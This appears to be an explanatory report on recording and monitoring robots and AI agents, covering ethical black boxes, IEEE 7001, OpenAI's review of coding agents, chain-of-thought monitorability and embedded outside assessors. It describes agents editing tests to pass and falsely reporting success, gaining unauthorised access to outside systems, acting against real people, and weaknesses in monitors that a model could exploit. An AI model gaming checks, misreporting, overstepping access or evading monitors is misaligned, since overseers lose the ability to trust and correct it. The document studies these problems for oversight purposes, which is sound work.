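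*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a simulated investigation. In the scenario, "Paul", a warehouse worker, wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working alone, against his manager's advice, until a box drops on his face. The recorder stored twelve values a second, covering muscle signals, the frame's decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

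Mike said Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement by the frame at the time, which supported Paul. However, a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals, so the two investigators had little confidence in this finding. They could not establish whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

The investigators were much more confident about the box. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the frame had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it as part of the scenario. Only witnesses could tell the investigators about the argument, the manager's advice and Paul's decision not to wait for a replacement supervisor. The investigators recommended changes to the machine and to working practices, including a fail-safe to stop the frame from freezing under load and a rule that workers must obey an instruction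 to stop.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but also report that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is on and working, for this reason.

The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They also thought they should have studied the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive but incomplete. For example, an investigator who had seen the zeros first might have asked less about the scuffle.

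These exercises show that investigators can combine such a log with testimony. They do not measure how much the log adds, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The people involved were also close to the project. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed the method.

### Five groups, five kinds of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, the transparency standard introduced in the first section, covers other groups besides investigators. It sets separate transparency levels for each group, so a system can have a high level for one and a low level for another. In their 2021 paper on the draft standard, Winfield and colleagues apply it to an imaginary vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. The level numbers are in brackets.

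| Group | What the levels ask for | Target for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual (1), an interactive guide (2), answers to "why did you just do that?" (3) and "what would you do if...?" (4) | Manual and online guide (1 and 2) |
| Wider public | The robot identifies itself as a machine (1); higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects | Lights and sounds, visible sensors, a public notice about stored data (1 and 2) |
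| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the maker tested the system; higher levels may need source code and test materials | Safety certificate, description of the system and a simulation (3) |
| Accident investigators | A recording device (1), a log of inputs, commands and movements (2), decisions in a standard format (3), reasons (4), tools to visualise the log (5) | A log that includes decisions (3) |
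| Lawyers and expert witnesses | In the example: certified quality management (1), an ethical risk assessment (2), ethical governance (3), full audit trails (4) | All four (4) |

Suppose this robot bumps into a patient at night. The log gives an investigator the time and the robot's decision to keep moving. A nurse deciding whether to switch the robot off needs a light or a sound rather than a file. A certifier needs a simulation to estimate how often such a collision would happen in other buildings. A lawyer may ask whether the company had considered the risk of collisions, and the answer is in documents written before the robot started logging.

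The cleaning robot's log also leaves out the reasons for decisions, which Winfield and colleagues consider unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. But the delivery robot weighs a deadline against a patient's space, so an ethics board would need level 4 to see which rule made it wait. The cleaning robot's log stores no personal data either, while the 2022 draft has fields for camera images and sound recordings. After a collision with a patient, an image might be both the most useful evidence and the most intrusive.

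A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a robot with a user manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without listing its level for each group, so a hospital should ask for that list.

### What flight recorders suggest about live access

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement, but investigators still ask for more data. US rules required cockpit voice recorders to keep only the last two hours of sound. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had proposed raising this to 25 hours for new aircraft, as Europe had done in 2021. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, had sought the change since 2018, and its *Recommendations Spotlight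 Archive* records that the FAA has adopted it. After a cargo jet crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators could not determine what the cockpit displays had shown the crew. Their report, quoted by Air Freight News, said a cockpit camera could have provided this information.

Pilots work with these recorders under rules about who may use the data and for what. Winfield and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines keep their safety teams separate from line management for the same reason. Staff are more willing to report mistakes if the reports cannot be used to discipline them.

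The ethical black box does not fit easily into this arrangement. Winfield and Jirotka want it to help establish accountability and responsibility, and the IEEE standard's readers include lawyers. If a hospital robot's recordings can be used against a nurse, staff may avoid talking near the robot or switch it off when something goes wrong. One log cannot easily serve both learning and assigning blame, so somebody has to decide in advance which the data are for.

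Streaming the investigators' data live to a supervisor and mission control would weaken the separation further. A manager could listen to a ward all day, whether or not an accident had happened. Witnesses would also be less independent. If the nurse had watched the log on a tablet during the accident, investigators could not easily tell what the nurse saw in the corridor from what was on the screen. Copies on more devices would also give hackers more places to steal the data from. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, warns that even a recorder inside the robot creates a new target for data theft.

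Live access would have helped Rose, though. The robot's connection had been failing for up to a day before anybody found her, and an engineer who saw this could have repaired it. The engineer would have needed only the connection status and a fault warning, not the sound and pictures from her home. A live feed could carry a few such fields, while the full recording stayed sealed in the robot until an investigator had a reason to open it. The recording would also cover periods when the connection failed, which the live feed would miss.

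### From robots to AI agents

In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) acknowledged that the draft, version 0.1, was incomplete. It specified the data but not, for example, the hardware, and Winfield promised further versions. The team later presented the draft to British policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable. By March 2025, RoboTIPS had reported that it had presented a conference poster on its investigations and been a finalist for a research award, but it had not reported a second version of the standard. The published transparency standard, IEEE (2021), is still listed as active, without amendments.

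*Embodied AI* recommends that future standards require robots to carry black boxes that record sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. It notes that the standards body ISO announced plans in May 2025 for a standard on humanoid robots, which could include this requirement.

Other proposals apply the idea to AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep all inputs and outputs of each model and the software around it. It would also limit access to these records, much as aviation does. An ordinary incident report would contain a redacted log, and investigators of a serious case would get a fuller one.

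*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need a record of every step the agent took before the incident, including its reasoning text and, most importantly, its context (everything the model could read at each step). An attacker's instruction on a web page may be in the context only briefly and leave no trace afterwards. For stored memory that the agent cannot change, the log needs only a version number, if one exists. Otherwise, it should hold a full copy of the memory.

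Developers have begun to build such recorders. *AgentTrace* (2026) adds structured logging to an agent at runtime without changing its code. *NovaFabric* (2026), billed as a black-box recorder, captures what an agent sends over the network, not just what its software logs. According to its documentation, model providers change their models without notice, so an investigator, unlike JPL with its rover, cannot count on replay and depends more on what the recorder stored at the time.

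There is no agreed format yet. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, compares the existing approaches on ten criteria, which cover where, what and how they log.

Overwriting old data also carries more risk for an agent than for a robot. When a robot injures someone, people usually notice within hours, while the recorder still holds the relevant data. An agent's harmful change to a program may go unnoticed for months. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a set period and extending it if an investigation begins, but this works only if somebody notices the problem before the period ends.

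## Monitoring at scale: OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

Harmful changes are less likely to go unnoticed for months if somebody reads every log soon after the agent finishes. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was doing this for the coding agents its own staff use. There are too many logs for people to read, so an AI model reads them first and passes the serious cases to humans.

The record of a coding session has two parts. Software stores every tool call, such as a command the agent ran or a file it changed, along with the result. The other part is the reasoning trace, which the model writes.

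### One session, step by step

The monitor at the time of the announcement was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the tool calls and the trace. The session below is invented but follows the steps of the real system.

1. At 10:00, an engineer asks the agent to fix a rounding error in a billing program without changing the tests.
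2. At 10:20, after two failed attempts, the agent writes in its trace that changing the expected value in the test would be quicker. It edits the test file, and the program passes.
3. The agent does other small jobs until 12:00, when the session ends. Its last message says that all tests pass.
4. By 12:30, the monitor has read the whole session and compared the engineer's instructions with the agent's actions.
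5. The monitor assigns a category, such as "worked around a restriction", and a severity.
6. If the severity is high enough, a person reads the session and decides what to do, for example undo the edit or warn the engineer.

The tool calls alone would show that the agent had edited a forbidden file, but not whether it had misunderstood the instruction. The trace makes a misunderstanding unlikely, because the agent wrote that it was taking a shortcut.

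### The first five months

IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported the system's early results. In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions and reviewed each within 30 minutes of its end. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues its own hidden plan. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour.

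If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor read about 133,000 sessions a day. At five minutes per session, one day's sessions would take a person 11,000 hours to read, a day's work for about 1,400 people. The moderate alerts came to about seven a day, which a small team can study properly. Other developers also use AI to monitor their agents, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical.

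OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. If the remaining 0.1% of traffic held 0.1% of sessions, 20,000 sessions would have gone unread, 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Coverage was lower outside coding. Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in October 2026 that 99.2% of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, compared with only about 75% to 94% of other agent traffic from strong models.

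### Why a perfect match can hide missed cases

According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many cases both missed.

A small number of reports cannot rule out a low miss rate. If the monitor misses a share m of misbehaving sessions, and employees report n of those sessions at random, the chance that the monitor flags all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 30 reports, a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaving sessions would flag all 30 only about 4% of the time, but one that misses 1% would do so 74% of the time. At a 1% miss rate, the monitor would still miss a thousand out of a hundred thousand misbehaving sessions.

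The larger problem is that employees report only what they notice, so their reports are not a random sample of the misbehaviour. Suppose that 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, of which 800 cause visible trouble, such as a broken program, and 200 look like ordinary work. Employees report 50 of the visible ones. If the monitor flags all 800 visible cases and none of the others, it catches every reported case but misses 20% of the misbehaviour. More reports of the same kind would not reveal the missed cases.

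Measuring how much misbehaviour the monitor misses requires planting sessions with known misbehaviour, including some that look ordinary, and counting how many it flags. Anthropic tested its human users this way by inserting a dangerous command into their sessions. OpenAI's red-teaming could provide such a measurement if the number of alerts is divided by the number of attempts.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out what a developer should have to demonstrate. Among their claims are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Trust is a problem because developers often build the monitor from their own models, so it may share the agent's blind spots or even cover for it.

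OpenAI runs several monitors over each session, including older models. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases.

### Too late to stop the action

In the invented session, the agent edits the test at 10:20 and the monitor may not finish until 12:30. An engineer can still reverse the edit then, but nobody could have retrieved a confidential file if the agent had sent one to a stranger.

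The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so the delay between an action and its review can be much longer in a long session. An agent that does something harmful in the first hour of a ten-hour task could work for nine more hours before the review begins. By Manheim and Homewood's definitions, the review is oversight rather than control, but it can still limit the damage and prevent a repeat, since staff can withdraw the agent's access, repair the program and search other sessions for the same behaviour.

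A monitor could prevent actions if the software held each tool call until the monitor approved it. Aegis, the filter described in the first section, does this in milliseconds, but it checks one call at a time. The edit to the test file is a violation only because of what the engineer said 20 minutes earlier, so a monitor has to read the earlier conversation to recognise it. Having a large model reread the session before every call would slow the agent and use a great deal of computing. A false alarm would also interrupt someone's work, whereas in a later review it only takes up a reviewer's time.

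### The incidents of 2026

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) describes a series of cases in which agents from several AI companies took unauthorised actions. In the best documented case, in July, OpenAI's agents gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitor of written reasoning for these evaluations, so it could not have detected the signs in those sessions. The 99.9% in the March announcement was a share of coding traffic, so it could be accurate even though a different and riskier use of agents had no such monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of the explanation, along with flaws in training and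 difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way out.

OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the old records and found it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is another test on a known case, and the alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it. According to Singh, security staff noticed unexpected activity weeks before the breach and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The team that handled a later problem did not know what the earlier team had found, and the evaluations resumed after a repair. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying who may stop an evaluation and who may restart it.

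Singh also argues that more records do not automatically mean more oversight. A reviewer can understand everything in one session and still miss that a discovery made there changed what agents did in another. Any system that reads sessions one by one has this weakness. Suppose one agent notes where a password is stored and a second agent uses the password an hour later. Each session may look minor by itself, so a person or a program has to connect them.

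The investigation afterwards had the same problem of volume. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had six days to study more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, including one that had taken part in the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. Investigators in that position should at least give the same transcripts to a model from another developer and have people check a random sample of the results.

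### The system since August

*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes changes that OpenAI announced on 18 August. In the new multi-stage system, classifier models first sort activity into suspicious and ordinary. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, reasoning and actions. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools.

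The new target is to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity", whereas the March figure was measured from the end of a session. If a classifier flagged the edited test at 10:21, staff would have an alert by 10:51, with more than an hour of the session left. They could still stop the agent's later actions, but not the edit itself. The target does not limit how long detection can take.

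Monitoring in stages saves computing, because the investigators, which use more of it, read only what the classifiers pass on. But each added stage can also miss cases. If the classifiers catch 90% of misbehaving sessions and the investigators confirm 90% of those, the whole system catches 81%. To measure that overall rate, OpenAI would need to plant test cases at the start of the process and count how many produce alerts at the end, not just test each stage separately.

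### Can a reasoning trace replace a symbolic log?

A trace can contain everything in the hospital robot's log entry, but in ordinary language, so a reader does not need a list of codes. It can also include things that no designer thought to create a field for, such as the agent's statement that a shortcut would be quicker.

But a trace may contain none of these. An ethics board can find every decision in which the hospital robot put a patient's space ahead of a deadline by searching the symbolic log for Rules 4 and 12. To find every session in which a coding agent put speed ahead of an instruction, a model has to read and interpret each trace, and it may make mistakes. If a rule is missing from a symbolic planner's log, the planner did not apply it, but an agent whose trace doesn't mention an instruction may have forgotten it or taken it into account without writing anything.

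Traces therefore give a monitor good leads, but they are a poor basis for statistics about rules. How useful the leads are depends on how often traces reveal what drove the behaviour, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Evidence that traces are useful

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 test environments and use three designs.

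| Design | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the task, then test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed | Add a hint that points to an answer |
| Process | Choose a task with few valid solutions, then test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome property | Choose a task whose result can be checked, then test whether the monitor can predict it | Whether a program cheats on its tests |

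The intervention design is closest to the test of faithfulness in the first section. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 of 100 attempts without a hint and in 90 of 100 with one. The hint must account for most of the difference. If the traces derive the answer without ever mentioning the hint, they have left out a cause.

OpenAI's score, G-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches 100% but clears none, so it scores zero.

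Monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the trace than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. Results were poor on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the average can be good even when one kind of behaviour is rarely visible in traces.

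Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, helped the monitor further. Most of the benefit came from the trace the model wrote while preparing its reply, so an investigator who keeps only an agent's answers would lose the more informative part.

OpenAI acknowledges that the evaluation has limits. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and each evaluation covers only one aspect of reasoning. Well-behaved models also misbehave too rarely in tests to give the monitor much to detect.

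A trace would be less useful if models could decide what to leave out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested this with more than 13,000 tasks and 13 models. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often wrote that they were failing to comply but kept failing. Telling them someone was monitoring them raised the rate slightly.

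OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. The conclusion rests on an indirect measure, because a model that cannot write in lowercase might still be able to leave out an incriminating sentence. The ideal test would use a model that had something to hide.

### Evidence that they may become less useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, warned that the opportunity to read models' reasoning might be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end that opportunity. In May 2026, UK AISI published a report, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, that mapped how oversight could weaken. All three publications were mostly forecasts, but by December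 UK AISI had measurements from its tests of new models, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI study in which models answered maths problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing could also make a fairly complicated decision without leaving any reasons to read. Maths problems are self-contained, however, and an agent working for days on a large program probably still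 needs written notes.

The newer models were also better at omitting specified content from their traces when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from November, found that models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without a reasoning trace. Some changes to a model's internal design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. In March, however, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning cut one small model's control by more than a factor of ten. The effect apparently depends on the model and the training,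 so neither result justifies a general rule. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

Training can also do damage if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but it accidentally graded them for several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that strong enough pressure would cause a loss.

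A long, readable trace can also be wrong. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the action would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A monitor that accepted the written reasons might treat such a session as harmless, so monitors should check a trace's factual claims against the rest of the record.

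UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade. Its definition of monitorability covers actions, outputs and other available evidence as well as reasoning, so a monitor that loses the reasoning trace can still use the rest. That remaining evidence would be much less useful when the same action could be either a mistake or a deliberate violation.

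Developers can give up some performance to keep traces useful. In its December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in the comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

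Extra training may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace C is informative about its output Y. This is measured by mutual information, I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading the trace. If half of a model's answers are unsafe, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the next answer is unsafe. The trace provides the full bit if the reader can always tell from it whether the answer is unsafe, and none if it reads the same either way.

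The method improved monitorability in all three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged traces. But a trace can let a reader predict an action without explaining it. The module that wrote "patient ahead" every time glare stopped the hospital robot would also score well, because a reader could predict every stop from the false reason. Such a trace could help OpenAI's monitor find sessions worth investigating, but an ethics board could not use it to decide which rule to change.

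## Ethics boards and outside assessors at AI companies

OpenAI's monitor sends its alerts to OpenAI's staff. An ethics board judging the company's conduct needs its own way to find out what the agents did, or it can judge only the company's account. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises and read some internal records directly, which is closer to what such a board would need.

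### What a board can decide, and who picks it

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six jobs a board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases of models and research, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's ethical principles and act as a contact for whistleblowers. How much a decision log would help with any of these depends on whether the board's decisions bind the company, who appoints its members and what information it can demand.

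Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's AETHER committee only advises the company's leaders. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. Its advice therefore works best if the board can speak to the directors directly and they have the expertise, powers and will to act on it. A board might also have the right to veto or at least delay a release.

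Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for AI in policing. In June 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The board would not have learned of the plan from a decision log, because managers made the plan and a log records a system's decisions. The board needed a right to be told about such plans in advance.

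Disputes over appointments can end a board before it does any work. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it because of resistance to some of the members. Less visibly, a company that appoints members can also decline to reappoint those who ask awkward questions. One remedy is to make the board a separate legal entity with a contract. Facebook partly did this by setting up a trust to fund the Oversight Board, although it chose the first co-chairs itself.

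Ethics board members often lack information more than any other resource, because they tend to work part-time. Schuett and colleagues warn that a part-time board may not manage a proper review of risk management, and that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they think the board is doing it. Vague principles make the job harder. Before anyone can search a log for breaches of "be socially beneficial", one of Google's AI principles, the board has to turn it into a rule with defined facts, like those in GRACE.

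### What Meta told its Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has more power than most ethics boards, but in 2021 it learned that it knew little about a programme called cross-check. Under cross-check, posts by certain high-profile users got an extra review before Facebook (now Meta) enforced its rules against them.

Early that year, Facebook asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump and to advise it on how to treat political leaders. Facebook did not mention cross-check, and the board learned of the programme only when it asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. In its decision that May, the board asked Facebook to explain cross-check and publish its error rates. Facebook answered that the system applied to "a small number of decisions" and that it could not feasibly track those rates.

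In September, The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had exempted some of them from all enforcement and had left up rule-breaking posts by others pending staff reviews that often never happened.

Facebook then admitted to the board that it should not have written "a small number", and explained that the number had seemed small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day. This is plausible, and it shows why a board should ask for counts. Meta was later making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so if cross-check had affected only one in a thousand, that would still have been 100,000 a day.

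In a report that October, the board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". By its own count, the board had asked Facebook 156 questions about its first cases and received full answers to 130. That answer rate is only limited evidence of cooperation, because a board can ask only about things it has some reason to suspect.

After the newspaper's report, Facebook agreed to give the board documents on cross-check and asked it to review the programme. The board published its opinion in December 2022. It found that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, although Meta had said it protected them. Decisions on posts by listed users took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules could stay up in the meantime. Meta accepted most of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part, but refused to mark the protected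 accounts publicly.

The board could have discovered the programme much earlier from a log of moderation decisions with a field such as "removal delayed: account on protected list", if it had been free to search the whole log. It could then have counted the entries without knowing the programme's name. The complete file on Trump's account would have shown only that one account was on a list, not that millions of others were.

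### METR's proposal for unreleased models

An outside assessor of an AI company has the same difficulty, because the company knows which incidents it has recorded and which models it has not released. On 14 October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that also studied OpenAI's monitoring, proposed a way for outsiders to assess the risk that companies lose control of unreleased models. Assessors would survey the misbehaviour that the company has on record and test whether that record understates the risk.

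METR had already tried something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) covers incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests, in which some agents cheated. METR rated the incidents on two scales: how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended, and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits when a task was hard. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

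The second finding depends on how complete the record is. An agent that hid its actions well would not appear in it, and one that ran while a monitor was switched off, as happened before the Hugging Face breach, might not appear either.

To find out what monitors could miss, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because models at the time had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for them. UK AISI has since found newer models solving harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which weakens that conclusion.

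For the new assessments, METR asks for access that includes internal transcripts and the use of AI models at roughly 400 million input tokens a minute. Input tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

If a share p of transcripts contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many transcripts an assessor must read to reduce that chance to about 5%, assuming each transcript is 100,000 tokens long.

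| Share of transcripts with the misbehaviour | Transcripts to read | Time at 400 million tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 12.5 hours |

At this rate, an assessor could also read everything instead of a sample. The roughly 133,000 sessions that OpenAI's monitor reviewed each day would take about 33 minutes to read. This assumes that the model reading them recognises every example, which no monitor does.

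### Assessors inside Anthropic

The day after METR published its proposal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

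Until then, METR had worked under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. With the new team, METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This difference makes sense because reviewers who see less confidential information have less of it to reveal.

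The new assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, and did not test METR's two-part design. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

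The redactions make it hard for the public to judge that disagreement. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young for an assessor simply to verify a company's claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. An ethics board with access to the unredacted evidence would not be limited by the redactions, but the public would then have to trust the board.

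### The pilot at OpenAI

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce on 13 November 2026, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, starting in early December. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

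| | Jurkovic and colleagues' review | METR's team at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models with their reasoning traces, selected tests, and many transcripts from past training and test runs |
| Company's power over the public report | Veto and redaction | Redaction in agreed categories | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
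| What the assessor can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected the conclusions |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The list of refused requests may be the most useful page of the report for judging whether the committee is seeing a fair selection. The Oversight Board had no equivalent list of what Facebook had chosen not to mention.

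### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

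Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms. Since then, METR has publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, which suggests that friendships do not prevent criticism. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners, so the point about revocable authority still stands.

Funding raises a similar question. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying a firm to assess it even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering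 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such assessors should see or how they should report it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

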